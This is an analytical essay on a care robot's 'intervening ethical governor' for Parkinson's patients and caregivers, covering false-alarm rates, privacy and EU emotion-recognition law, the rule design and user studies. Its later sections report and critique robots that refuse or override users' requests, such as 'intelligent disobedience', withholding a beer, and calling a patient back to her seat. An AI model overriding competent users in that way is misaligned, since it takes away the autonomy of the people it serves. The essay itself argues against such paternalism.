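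One remedy is to require two positive windows in a row, much as the yelling detector requires the loudness to last. If errors are independent, the chance of two false positives in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. That gives about 0.06 false alarms an hour, or one every 17 hours. If each breach fills two windows, the governor detects slightly fewer breaches, because it has to classify both windows correctly.

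| Alarm after | True alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive window | 1.8 | 6 | 23% |
| Two in a row, independent errors | 1.6 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Two in a row, when half of false positives lead to another | 1.6 | 3 | 35% |

The last row is closer to what a real robot would face. Someone who is talking loudly from excitement will probably still be excited six seconds later, and a baseline that the software sets too low at the start stays too low for the whole session. Requiring a third or fourth window won't help much with errors like these. It would help more to combine evidence that goes wrong for different reasons, such as a loud voice and a signal from the patient's paddle.

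Waiting also makes the two-window test miss some breaches. It would almost never detect a single shouted insult, however hurtful, and it would be too slow for the wet floor case.

### Listening all the time

The governor has to process a full hour of private conversation to catch two outbursts of a few seconds each. Arkin and colleagues count privacy as part of dignity, so this monitoring takes away some of the dignity the robot is supposed to protect. Shim and Arkin promise to store the patient's information securely, but they set no limit on how long the robot may keep recordings and don't discuss the caregiver's privacy.

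Arkin and colleagues also imagine a robot that learns about the patient's psychological states at home and reports patterns to a practitioner, such as how consistently her mood has been depressed. This could help a patient whose doctor can't read her face, but it could also give the clinic access to things she said at home.

Engineers could reduce the intrusion by having the software delete the sound as soon as it has computed its statements. The seat pad and the loudness measurement don't need words, but the foul-language detector would still need a transcript, at least briefly.

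In the European Union, whether a robot can legally infer a caregiver's emotions may depend on whether the caregiver is an employee. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers employers who use such systems. The European Commission has published non-binding guidelines on the ban.

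Under those guidelines, a workplace is any physical or virtual space where people work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The Dutch data protection authority includes home working environments. A patient's living room would therefore probably count when a paid caregiver works there.

The patient isn't a worker, so the ban presumably doesn't stop a robot from estimating her shame, just as it doesn't cover systems that read the emotions of a shop's customers. It presumably doesn't cover a husband who cares for his wife unpaid either. But if the caregiver is paid, the adaptor's compassion classifier would infer an employee's emotions at work from her face and voice, which the law prohibits. Calling compassion an attitude wouldn't exempt the classifier from the ban, because the guidelines treat attitudes and emotions as equivalent.

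The classifier might qualify for the medical exception. ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines* describes the exception as covering systems with a clearly defined medical purpose, such as diagnosing a patient from voice or movements. However, the Future of Privacy Forum reports that therapeutic systems qualify only if they are medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Their use must also be necessary and proportionate, and general monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify.

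A research prototype would probably fail the first of these tests. Even a certified robot would be an odd fit, since the emotion is the caregiver's but the patient is the one being treated. Its makers would also have to explain why a less invasive method, such as the patient's paddle, wasn't enough. The safety exception seems no easier to meet, because it protects life and health, which a caregiver's lack of warmth doesn't usually endanger.

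The governor's loudness check is easier to defend because the Act doesn't count detecting a raised voice as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Shim and Arkin's rule treats yelling as a sign of anger, but it applies to the patient. An engineer who added a yelling detector for a paid caregiver would be safer recording only that her voice was 12 dB above its baseline for six seconds, and the robot shouldn't then ask whether she is upset. The ban also doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, though it is less clear how this applies to a transcript of speech.

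Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban still counts as high-risk, which brings further duties. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a new law had postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

Data protection law applies in the meantime. In a 2022 case, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings of customers and employees. The authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position. A hired caregiver whose employer supplied the robot would be in a similar position and might not feel free to object to it.

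## From a broken rule to a spoken or gestured response

Once its evidence is on the blackboard, the intervening governor must determine which rules someone has broken and how the robot should respond. The weapons governor only had to permit or suppress a proposed attack. A robot that sits with a patient and a caregiver must either let the conversation continue or speak up, and a remark that suits a shouting patient won't suit a silent one.

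Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules. A rule keeps the main fields of a weapons constraint and gains one more, the response output, which is a label that leads to a set of suitable actions. The rule against yelling looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Two guides to handling anger and a manual for outpatient treatment |
| Active | Yes |
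| Brief description | The patient is yelling |
| Full description | Yelling is a sign of anger, which the caregiver or the robot should bring under control |
| Logical form | The patient's voice is over the threshold AND has stayed there too long |
| Response output | g₁ |

The logical form describes the breach, even for obligations. The obligation to stay in the session, for example, has a logical form that becomes true when the seat has been empty for too long. Prohibitions and obligations work the same way here, unlike in the weapons governor. A rule of either type "fires" when its logical form is true, and the governor passes on the rule's response output. The label "prohibition" or "obligation" is there for human readers.

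### Where the six rules came from

The three rules about anger cite the same three sources. The first is an American Psychological Association (APA) page on controlling anger. The second is advice on angry patients from the Healthcare Providers Service Organization (HPSO), which is partly about protecting practitioners from legal action. The third is *Substance Abuse* (Center for Substance Abuse Treatment, 2006), a US government manual for clinicians who treat drug and alcohol problems in intensive outpatient programmes. Shim and Arkin label it "OT manual", using "OT" for outpatient treatment, not occupational therapy.

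The manual's advice on angry clients in group therapy lists four problem behaviours: yelling, foul language, interrupting, and being mean or insulting. The first three became the governor's anger rules, in the same order. The fourth has no rule of its own, perhaps because software can measure a raised voice more easily than meanness.

The other rules do draw on occupational therapy, specifically Linda Tickle-Degnen's work on therapeutic rapport, which includes a chapter in an occupational-therapy textbook. Tickle-Degnen collaborated with Arkin's laboratory on the Parkinson's project.

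| Rule | Type | Clinical sources | Response output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No yelling | Prohibition | APA, HPSO, *Substance Abuse* | g₁ |
| No foul language | Prohibition | The same three | g₂ |
| No interrupting | Prohibition | The same three | g₃ |
| No withdrawn silence | Prohibition | Work on rapport | g₄ |
| Stay until the session ends | Obligation | Work on rapport | g₅ |
| Keep the session safe | Obligation | *Substance Abuse*, work on rapport | g₆ |

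Addiction treatment is a weak basis for the robot's responses. The manual recommends groups of 8 to 12 clients, and a counsellor who confronts an angry client is protecting everyone else in the room. A woman sorting pills with her husband has no group to disrupt. The manual's advice on anger also wasn't written for people with a disease that weakens the voice and reduces facial expression.

### Choosing the words and the gesture

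The governor gets from a fired rule to a response in five steps:

1. It compares each active rule with the evidence and collects the response outputs of the rules that fire.
2. It ranks them in an order that an expert fixed in advance. The only ranking that Shim and Arkin spell out puts safety above everything else. If rules of equal rank fire together, the governor picks one at random.
3. It fetches the action set for each response output, starting with the highest-ranked, and removes actions that have recently failed.
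4. It picks one phrase and one gesture at random from the highest-ranked set.
5. It goes through the remaining sets and adds any gestures that don't need the same motors. It adds no more phrases, because the robot speaks only one at a time.

There are four action sets for the six rules:

| Action set | Rules that lead to it | Phrases | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Yelling, foul language, interrupting | "Oh, are you upset little bit?" or "Let's calm down now." | Turn the head to the patient, or make a calming hand gesture |
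| Quiet | Silence | "You are not speaking a lot today. Do you feel bad?", a request to answer the questions, or a joke | Turn the head to the patient, or make a cheering hand gesture |
| Stay | Leaving the seat | A request to come back and continue, or an invitation to follow the robot back | Turn the head to the patient, point to the therapy place, or make another hand gesture |
| Safety | Risk to either person | "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." | Turn the head to the patient, or make a stopping hand gesture |

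Three rules share the angry set, so the robot's remark doesn't depend on which of them was triggered. A patient who cheerfully talks over her husband may hear "Let's calm down now", as she might if she had screamed at him.

The governor's random choice between phrases also ignores the order in the clinical advice. Under the manual, counsellors listen first, so that the client feels understood, and set limits only if the client stays angry. The two angry phrases roughly match those stages, since one is a question and the other an instruction, but the robot would begin with the instruction about half the time. A fixed order would be easy to program and would follow the manual more closely.

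Jokes are a riskier option. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) describes a study by Stoll, Jung and Fussell in which people watched videos of a robot or a human using humour to defuse a quarrel between roommates. Viewers found both friendly and aggressive jokes less appropriate from the robot than from the human, but accepted self-deprecating jokes from either. The governor's quiet set calls only for "appropriate jokes", and a patient with a masked face may give the robot little sign of how they received a joke.

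Gestures can be combined if they use different motors, even if their meanings conflict. The robot could turn its head as part of the safety response and add the calming hand gesture from the angry set, since one uses the neck and the other an arm. It would then warn the patient of danger while motioning for her to settle down.

### Thirty seconds of pill sorting

The pill-sorting case shows how the steps fit together. Suppose yelling has a margin of 10 dB and a time limit of 5 seconds, and an empty seat has a time limit of 20 seconds (all three numbers are invented). Suppose also that the governor tests its rules every six seconds and the camera has detected the water on the floor.

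At the first test, the woman has been speaking 12 dB above her usual level for six seconds, so the yelling rule fires. She has just stood up, and her seat hasn't been empty long enough for the stay rule to fire. The safety rule fires because her file lists past falls and she is heading for a wet floor.

Safety outranks yelling, so the governor's ordered list is {g₆, g₁}. It fetches the safety set first, which contains only one phrase, so the robot says "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now." If the random draw also selects the stopping gesture, the robot raises a hand. The governor then checks the angry set, ignores its phrases and adds a head turn.

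This is better than asking a woman who is about to slip whether she is upset, but the phrase doesn't mention the floor. She has just said she will skip her evening dose, so she could reasonably think the robot is talking about that. The rule format causes this problem because it uses the same label, g₆, for every danger the governor finds.

The outcome also depends on when the governor tests its rules. Priority matters only when rules fire at the same time. If the governor tested continuously, the yelling rule would fire just after the fifth second, before the woman stood up, and the robot might be halfway through "Let's calm down now" when the safety rule fired. Shim and Arkin don't explain whether a warning can cut off a remark the robot has already started.

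Suppose she lowers her voice but keeps walking. If the governor detects the same breach again after an intervention, it treats that intervention as ineffective and stops using it.

| Time | Rules that fire | What the robot can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Safety, yelling | Give the warning, raise a hand and turn its head |
| 12 s | Safety | Nothing new to say, though perhaps another gesture |
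| 18 s and 24 s | Safety | Nothing, if the other gesture failed too |
| 30 s | Safety, leaving the seat | Perhaps ask her to come back |

By the second test, the only safety phrase has failed. If the filter removes whole actions rather than separate phrases and gestures, the robot could repeat the warning once with a different gesture before using up the safety set.

At 30 seconds, the woman has been out of her seat for 24 seconds, so the stay rule fires as well. The robot hasn't used any of the phrases in the stay set, but the published design doesn't specify whether a lower-ranked set may supply the words when the highest-ranked one is empty. If not, the robot stays silent while the woman, who has a history of falls, walks across a wet floor. If so, the robot asks her to come back and continue the session, which could lead her across the wet patch again if she has already passed it.

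The filter makes sense for remarks about mood, because someone who has ignored "Let's calm down now" is unlikely to welcome it a second time. It makes much less sense for warnings, which should be repeated for as long as the danger lasts. Engineers could exempt safety warnings from the filter, or add phrases that name the danger and then call on the caregiver, who can take the woman's arm.

The filter may also assess her response too soon. Parkinson's slows movement, so the woman might decide to obey the warning but need more than six seconds to stop and turn round. The governor would then count the warning as a failure while she was complying. Its short-term history includes the latency of past interventions, which could help, but somebody would have to decide how long to wait for each kind of response.

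Another approach is to handle emergencies outside the ethical rules. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), an assistive robot follows ethical rules with exceptions, but the designers assign severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program. Warnings would then not have to pass through a filter meant for tactful remarks.

### Whose conduct the rules cover

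Shim and Arkin say their goal is to protect the dignity of both patients and caregivers, but only the safety rule covers anything beyond the patient's conduct. Nallur writes that the governor intervenes when either the patient or the carer breaks a rule, which fits the stated goal better than it fits the rules.

Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz published this criticism, and Scheutz was a collaborator on the Parkinson's project. They observe that the rules concern the patient's behaviour and that the robot in the demonstration videos always addresses the patient. They also report that older viewers found the robot judgmental except when it enforced safety. They think a robot might need to step in when other people misunderstand, rush, blame or stigmatize a patient, take away her agency or show her too little empathy. The governor has no rule for any of these behaviours.

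The designers could have chosen differently, because both clinical sources set standards for the professional. The manual's advice on angry clients also tells counsellors not to raise their own voices and to avoid a power struggle. The work on rapport, as Shim and Arkin summarize it, describes how a caregiver establishes mutual attention and a positive bond. Shim and Arkin's rules made the patient's behaviour the condition and gave the professional's response to the robot, so they contained no standard that the caregiver could break.

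Difficulty of detection doesn't explain the omission either. A caregiver's shout is probably easier to detect than a patient's, since Parkinson's hasn't affected the caregiver's voice.

The obligation to stay is the hardest rule to defend, because adults are entitled to end a conversation. Shim and Arkin describe staying until the end of the session as the patient's duty, and they treat an attempt to leave as avoidance of a difficult situation. Sometimes it is, and a therapist may have good reason to encourage a patient to finish. But if a caregiver has just insulted the patient, leaving may be the patient's most dignified response. The governor would detect the patient's departure but not the insult, and would have the robot ask her to return.

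The care robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) starts from almost the opposite position, with a first rule that forbids it to disobey the user's instructions. The software also scores each possible action for its effect on the resident's autonomy, giving the highest score to following her instructions and the lowest to physically restraining her. Neither the rule nor the scoring would make the robot call the woman back to her chair. However, a second rule requires the robot to tell a care worker if she acknowledges a reminder and then doesn't take her medication.

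Some caregivers want a robot that manages the patient. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz cite a study by Moharana and colleagues of people caring for someone with dementia, usually a spouse or close relative. These caregivers found it hard to restrict the freedom of a person they loved, so they wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and get that person to take medication, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food. A robot that only corrects the patient isn't neutral, though an exhausted caregiver would understandably want this help.

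Prospective users also disagree about whether a robot should correct people's manners. Draper and Sorell (2014), in *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People*, presented people in France, the UK and the Netherlands with a robot that tries to change an older person's rude behaviour, and some rejected the idea outright.

### Changing the rules

Shim and Arkin describe the six rules as extensible. They expected to add, delete and modify rules after focus groups of patients and caregivers had watched recordings of the robot in stressful scenarios. The rule format makes such changes fairly easy. For example, a rule against yelling by the caregiver would need a baseline for the caregiver's voice, a new response output and a few phrases that address the caregiver.

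Tahir and colleagues programmed a Nao robot to monitor both speakers in a conversation alike, tracking loudness, interruptions and how much each person spoke. According to Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, it would tell whoever was responsible "You are talking a lot" or "Please lower your volume", and when the conversation was going well it said "Good, carry on." Participants thought it was clear whom the robot was addressing, though some felt it interrupted them. They were misbehaving on request, so their reactions don't show how someone who was really angry would take the same remark.

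So the architecture itself can protect patients from caregivers. But the first set of rules reflects what its designers saw as a problem, and a robot installed with those rules would monitor patients.

An occupational-therapy expert on Parkinson's reviewed the rules before publication, and Shim and Arkin revised them in response. The expert wanted safety to come first and the interventions reworded so that they did not blame patients, and warned that instructions from clinical manuals can be a sensitive matter for people with Parkinson's. The revised phrases are gentler than the manual. "Let's calm down now", for example, includes the robot in the instruction, whereas the manual has counsellors name the unacceptable behaviour, tell the client that it isn't allowed and explain the consequences.

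Gentler wording helps only partly, because the robot still comments on the patient's conduct in front of the caregiver, often while turning its head towards her. The manual suggests asking withdrawn clients individually why they are quiet, whereas the robot would ask "Do you feel bad?" with the caregiver listening. A patient whose illness has made her voice faint might feel that the robot was blaming her for a symptom, however kindly it asked.

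The expert also thought that a patient's diagnosis and personal information should play a larger part in the rules. In the published design, this information mainly supplies the list of known dangers for the safety rule. If a patient's file also recorded a very soft voice, for instance, a clinician could switch off the silence rule by changing its "active" field.

Another defence is that the robot would have an ethical adaptor as well as the governor, and the adaptor would monitor caregivers too. But the adaptor responds only through body language, so the robot would speak about the patient's failings but respond to the caregiver's only by changing its posture, which the caregiver might not notice. The laboratory moved towards more equal treatment in 2018, when Pettinati and Arkin proposed their model that checks both people.

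Changing who the robot talks to may matter as much as changing the rules. One caregiver in the study by Moharana and colleagues wanted a robot to remind her that her husband's anger came from his dementia and not from any failure in her care. The governor could similarly respond to yelling by having the robot speak quietly to the caregiver instead of instructing the patient. This would only require adding a phrase to the angry set, but the phrase would have to be true of the particular patient. Parkinson's doesn't explain every outburst, and a patient with a legitimate complaint would not want the robot to attribute it to her illness.

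Rules for caregivers would create their own problems. Jenkins and Draper (2015), drawing on 21 focus groups with 123 participants, discuss using a care robot to police the behaviour of professional and family carers. They ask who should have access to the information it collects, and whether a robot that is an older person's companion may withhold information from health professionals. A spoken remark is over in seconds, but a record of a hired caregiver's outbursts could get her fired, even if some of the entries were false alarms.

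## When a robot may step in and how people judge it

Shim, Arkin and Pettinati published a test of the intervening governor in 2017. They installed it on a Nao robot and filmed four acted scenes in which a patient broke a rule and the robot stepped in with speech and movement. In each scene, the patient either had an angry outburst, withdrew from the conversation, tried to leave the session, or failed to follow a safety requirement.

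The team then showed the videos to older people and interviewed them. The project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, gives the target population as people aged 60 or over, and Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz report nine participants. The interviewers asked a standard set of open-ended questions about what the robot did and whether its responses were appropriate.

The viewers thought the safety intervention was the most appropriate and essential. They reacted badly to the other three, in which they felt the robot was ordering the patient about and criticizing her. They would have preferred the robot to alert the caregiver discreetly and let the caregiver handle the problem.

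Nine interviews can reveal objections that the designers hadn't thought of, but they can't show how common those objections are or isolate what made the safety scene acceptable. Tone is probably only part of the explanation, because if the robot used the published phrases, its safety warning ("Let's stop it now") was as much of an instruction as "Let's calm down now". But unlike a remark about shouting, a safety warning is about the situation rather than the person.

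Videos also can't show whether an intervention helps. The anger in the scenes was acted, so nobody really calmed down, and viewers don't lose face when a robot corrects a stranger. The acted breaches were presumably easy to recognize, but a real patient would also have to put up with the robot's false alarms.

The discreet alert that viewers suggested only works if the caregiver understands the patient. Pettinati and Arkin open their 2019 paper with a patient whose caregiver wonders aloud whether she is depressed and needs more support. The patient feels good about her independence, but she sits quietly because she doesn't want to contradict someone whose care she needs. An alert that she had gone quiet would strengthen the caregiver's mistaken suspicion that she is depressed.

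### Insults, toys and arguing couples

In *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict*, Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015) gave 57 teams (114 participants) a problem to solve. A confederate in each team made either a task-related or a personal attack. In some teams the robot tried to repair the damage, and in the others it did not intervene.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the robot's response to a personal attack made the groups more aware of the conflict, counteracting their tendency to suppress such moments. Jung and colleagues think the repair drew attention to the violation of a norm, and they still think robots could help teams by regulating conflict.

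Pettinati and Arkin also report that participants in the same experiment had a better impression of the person who insulted them if the robot had told that person off than if it had made a general remark about the task. The two results are compatible, since people can notice an insult more and resent it less once somebody has objected to it. But the robot responded to a single scripted insult in a team formed for the experiment. A married couple may have good reasons for letting a sharp remark pass, and a robot that draws attention to it takes that option away.

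The best evidence that a robot can improve how people handle a conflict comes from a study of young children. In *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening* (2018), Shen, Slovak and Jung observed 32 pairs of children aged 3 to 6 during a 50-minute play session with a robot called Keepon. In one of two randomly assigned conditions, Keepon only led the children through five activities. In the other, when both children wanted the same toy, it also pointed out the conflict and offered prompts, such as suggesting that they tell each other what they wanted or how they felt.

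Children were more likely to resolve their conflicts constructively when Keepon did this. The researchers concluded that its key function was to flag the start of a conflict. However, hidden experimenters controlled Keepon, so it didn't detect anything itself. The study therefore supports the timing and the prompts but doesn't show whether software could recognize the moment to step in, which is the governor's weakest point. Remote control is common in this field, and Mott, in a dissertation on socially assistive robots, describes it as the practice with children.

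The researchers doubted that the same approach would suit every child. Labroots (2018) quotes them as saying that another form of interaction might work better for children from poorer households, who tend to have less formal training in resolving conflicts. A robot in a playroom also relies on the authority adults have to interrupt a fight between four-year-olds, whereas nobody has the same general authority over a patient and her husband.

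Hoffman and colleagues tried a subtler approach with Kip1, the robotic lamp. It made a curious gesture when a couple talked calmly and a fearful, shivering one when they grew aggressive. According to Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, couples felt as comfortable beside it as beside a lamp that didn't react. Some paused after a gesture and changed the direction of the conversation, but the researchers reported no figures on how the lamp affected the arguments.

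Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe the cowering of Kip1, a robotic lamp, as evocative, and contrast it with the evaluative remarks of the Nao that told speakers to lower their volume. Kip1's cowering lets people draw their own conclusion, which threatens their dignity less than a reprimand. But cowering is also easier to misread, and it would be useless for warning somebody about a wet floor.

Pettinati and Arkin think that even the shiver is too prescriptive because it discourages people from raising their voices. They prefer transformative mediation, in which a mediator helps two people have the conversation they want without pushing them towards agreement or better manners. Their 2018 model therefore gives the robot the option of doing nothing. The robot should act only when the patient's dignity is under threat and otherwise let the relationship develop naturally. This role is more modest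 than the governor's, but it requires a much better understanding of the relationship than their 2019 detectors achieved.

People can also follow a robot's advice without coming to like robots more. Short and Matarić had a robot suggest goals to groups working on a shared task. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz report that participants carried out more than half of its suggestions, and those it spoke to more felt that their group was more cohesive. But on one measure, their attitudes towards robots were more negative after the task. So we can't conclude that a patient accepts the governor's right to ask her to sit down just because she does it.

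### How strongly to object

Brown and Levinson's politeness theory helps explain why a short remark can offend. In this theory, everyone has a public image, or "face", with two sides. Positive face is the wish to look good to others, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) notes that calling out a breach threatens both, because it makes the person look bad and seems like an attempt to control them.

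The paper proposes proportionality as the remedy. The more face a remark makes someone lose, the more moral good it should be able to do. By that standard, a robot can justify an embarrassing public warning about a fall, but not an equally embarrassing one about a mild swear word. The paper calls its own mathematical model of this balance naive. The governor does not weigh face against moral good, and its three anger rules share one set of phrases.

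A response that is too soft can also cause problems. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a study by Jackson and colleagues of robots that refuse orders for moral reasons. People liked a robot less if the politeness of its refusal didn't match the severity of the violation. Jackson and Williams also found that careless questions can weaken people's moral norms. If someone orders a robot to destroy a notebook it should leave alone, and the robot asks whether they mean the green one or the red one, the question implies that it is willing to destroy either.

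Silence could have a similar effect once people expect a robot to comment. If the governor objects when the patient shouts but not when the caregiver does, the patient may reasonably take its silence as approval.

All of this research on refusals concerns people who gave the robot an order and could expect an answer. A patient arguing with her husband hasn't asked the robot anything, so the same words probably impose more on her.

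When a robot objects, the help it offers may matter as much as its tone. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse while expressing worry that somebody could get hurt, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People rate each response from 1 to 7 for qualities such as appropriateness, trust and empathy, and for how much blame the robot would deserve if something went wrong. Offering a dolly has the advantage of getting the crate moved. The governor's phrases are requests for the patient to stop, calm down or come back, and offer little help with whatever upset her.

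The right amount of intervention also varies from person to person. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) compared two systems that differed only in when the robot stepped in, and participants didn't consistently prefer either. Some found the more active robot overbearing and felt it undermined their sense of competence. Others agreed it was more intrusive but valued the company, especially in unfamiliar surroundings. A single setting would be wrong for many people, so a patient should at least be able to make the robot intervene less.

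Few of these results come from people like the governor's intended users. People with Parkinson's have reacted positively to a robot that interviewed them about their health, although they preferred a human interviewer. But an interviewer asks questions that patients have agreed to answer and doesn't comment on their manners.

### What passers-by wrote in Karlsruhe

Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, took the question to a public square of sorts, an open exhibition space in the centre of Karlsruhe. For five days, visitors could read four short dilemmas on posters, choose what the robot should do and write down the possible consequences:

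- A child runs into the road. Should the robot stop the child or tell the parents?
- An elderly woman struggles to find change at a busy checkout. Should it help her or ask other customers to?
- Two children start fighting at school. Should it separate them or call a teacher?
- A young woman and an elderly man both need urgent care during a pandemic. Should it decide who goes first or wait for a doctor?

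Visitors left 65 notes. Many wanted the robot to stop the child in the road immediately, because a life was at stake and there was no time for discussion. Visitors were more hesitant about the school fight, and suggested watching, giving a verbal warning or fetching an adult. Several rejected any decision by the robot in the hospital case, while a few proposed criteria for choosing, such as the patients' family roles.

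Mital and colleagues think people's willingness to let a robot intervene depends on both the level of risk and whether they trust the robot to understand the situation. A child in traffic is easy to interpret, but two children wrestling may be enemies or friends. The older viewers of the governor's videos similarly distinguished safety from everything else, although they were judging acted care scenes, not dilemmas on posters.

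Visitors to the exhibit used the colour-coded notes inconsistently, so the researchers couldn't count how many people held each view. They also collected no information about who took part, and no visitor was personally affected by the robot's decision.

### Where the authority would come from

Public approval wouldn't settle whether a robot is entitled to intervene. Even if most visitors approved of a robot that nags smokers, the smoker could still object that it has no right to interfere. People who defend an intervention usually appeal to the harm it prevents, the person's earlier consent or a professional duty.

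Preventing harm is the most persuasive of these when one person is about to hurt another. A caregiver who grabs a patient's arm in anger has no claim to be left alone. Interfering with a choice that mainly affects the person making it is harder to justify. Philosophers call such interference paternalism when it is for the person's own good, and object to it because competent adults are entitled to run their own lives, even if they make bad choices.

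A warning about the wet floor is barely paternalistic, because the woman presumably doesn't want to fall. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill allowed a bystander to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But the woman who says she will skip her evening dose may know exactly what will happen and prefer it. The governor's safety rule would treat both cases as "the patient may be in danger" if missed medication was on its list.

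*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a care-home resident, Mohammed, who tells a robot to fetch his bag. The robot starts with fixed objectives, such as keeping him safe, and works out from his words and the context that he wants to relax with a cigarette from the bag. It then checks his order against its objectives, decides to override it and tries to resolve the conflict with him. The paper calls this "intelligent disobedience".

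Guide dogs are the familiar model for this kind of disobedience. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) uses the example of a robotic guide dog that refuses its blind owner's command to go because going isn't safe. That owner can't see the danger and would want to know about it, whereas Mohammed already knows what a cigarette is. Unless the robot has some further reason, such as a fire risk to the other residents, it is substituting its designers' priorities for his. The robot can, however, decide differently for different residents, depending on what it has stored about them.

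People who depend on robots for movement lose the most when robots refuse requests. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* includes a robot that won't bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. The refusal only delays him by a minute if he can walk to the fridge. Otherwise, the robot has in effect decided that he won't drink, even though refusing to fetch a beer may look much milder than taking one away.

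The same paper proposes letting the user override the robot's objection. That works when one person owns the robot and gives the orders. When a patient, a caregiver and perhaps a clinic are involved, someone first has to decide whose override counts. If only the caregiver can override the governor, the patient has one more thing in her home that she doesn't control.

Advance consent avoids much of this trouble. When the robot arrives, the patient could agree to a reminder at eight every evening and to a message to her husband after two missed doses. The robot would then be carrying out her wishes. Even the obligation to stay in the session would be easier to defend if she had asked the robot to encourage her to finish.

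Her consent to reminders doesn't cover public criticism, though, so the robot would need her consent for each kind of intervention. She can also change her mind. A competent person's current refusal normally outweighs her earlier agreement, unless she made that agreement specifically for times when her judgement might fail. Whether such a time has come is a clinical judgement that the governor can't make.

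A professional duty gives a robot only limited grounds to intervene. A nurse who learns of a missed dose may have to record it or tell a doctor, but she also has to respect a competent patient's refusal. A robot can help her record or report the missed dose, but that doesn't entitle it to override the refusal. This limit also applies at home. Some family caregivers would like a robot to get a relative to take medication, but a husband has no right to make his wife swallow a pill, so he can't give that right to a robot.

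Even a simple report to a nurse can affect a patient's dignity. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe an experiment they ran with Akerman in which a robot summarized a patient's progress to a health-care provider. One version emphasized how far the patient had complied with treatment, and the other emphasized the patient's choices and difficulties. Participants who read the second version thought the patient was more competent, honest and self-disciplined. "She refused her evening dose" and "She decided to skip her evening dose because it makes her feel sick" may describe the same event, but they could lead a nurse to treat her differently.

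### A ladder of responses

A robot has more choices than silence and intervention. The responses below run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Response | What the robot has to get right | What can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing serious will happen in the meantime | Respect for people's own way of dealing with things |
| Ask | There may be a problem | Real doubt about what the person wants or knows |
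| Remind | She may have forgotten, and she wanted reminders | Her earlier consent |
| Object | The risk or breach is real, and the remark fits its severity | A danger she may not have understood, or harm to somebody else |
| Call a person | Who should know, and how much | Her consent, a duty to report, or a danger that the robot can't handle |
| Physically block | The danger, her intention and the safety of its own movements | Serious and immediate harm, with no time for anything gentler |

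Uncertainty is one reason to stay low on the ladder. Suppose a response does good worth b when the robot is right about the breach and harm worth c when it is wrong. If p is the chance that it is right, the response does more good than harm on average when

p > c / (b + c).

In the earlier hypothetical hour of care, only 23% of the governor's alarms were correct. If a mistaken rebuke does as much harm as a justified one does good, the robot needs to be right more than half the time, so it should not rebuke anybody. A gentle question may do only a fifth as much harm when misplaced as it does good when needed. The robot then needs to be right more than 1/6 of the time, or about 17%, so it may ask. These values are invented, and c would rise if the robot kept asking. The formula also leaves out whether the robot is entitled to act. Even if it were certain the woman would skip her dose, it would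 have no right to force it on her.

The order of the rungs isn't fixed. The older viewers preferred that the robot speak discreetly to the caregiver rather than object to the patient's face, which places calling a person on a lower rung than objecting. But speaking to a husband who is already in the room is very different from sending a message to a clinic, because the message discloses something the patient may have wanted to keep at home.

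The robot also doesn't have to start at the lowest level of intervention. Asking the woman how she feels while she walks towards a wet floor would be absurd. The robot should first warn her, which informs her and leaves the decision to her, and call her caregiver if she doesn't stop. Blocking her way might be justified in principle, but she has a history of falls and could trip over a small humanoid.

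### Climbing it for the refused dose

The robot has far more time with the dose, so it should first wait. When the woman says she will skip it, she hasn't missed a dose yet. She is angry and may change her mind by evening. Her caregiver has also heard her, so an alert would give him no new information.

Once she is calmer, the robot could ask whether she still means to skip the dose and, if she wants to say, why. Her answer matters more than the refusal because she might feel sick after taking the pills, or her doctor might have changed the prescription without anyone updating the robot. She might also have refused only to end the argument. The governor's existing question about whether she is upset wouldn't distinguish between these reasons.

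It is appropriate for a robot to remind a woman when a dose is due if she has agreed to reminders. The robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* lets the resident acknowledge or snooze a reminder, which suits someone who is busy or has forgotten better than someone who has thought about it and decided not to take the dose. If she has already said no, a third reminder is pressure, and the robot would need the same justification for it as for an objection.

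The robot could reasonably object once, if it has accurate information about what skipping this drug may do. It should also offer some help, such as contacting the pharmacist about taking the dose later. Even if a programmer added missed doses to the governor's list of dangers, its only safety phrase, "I think it's not safe. Let's stop it now," would make no sense to someone who has just said that she is stopping.

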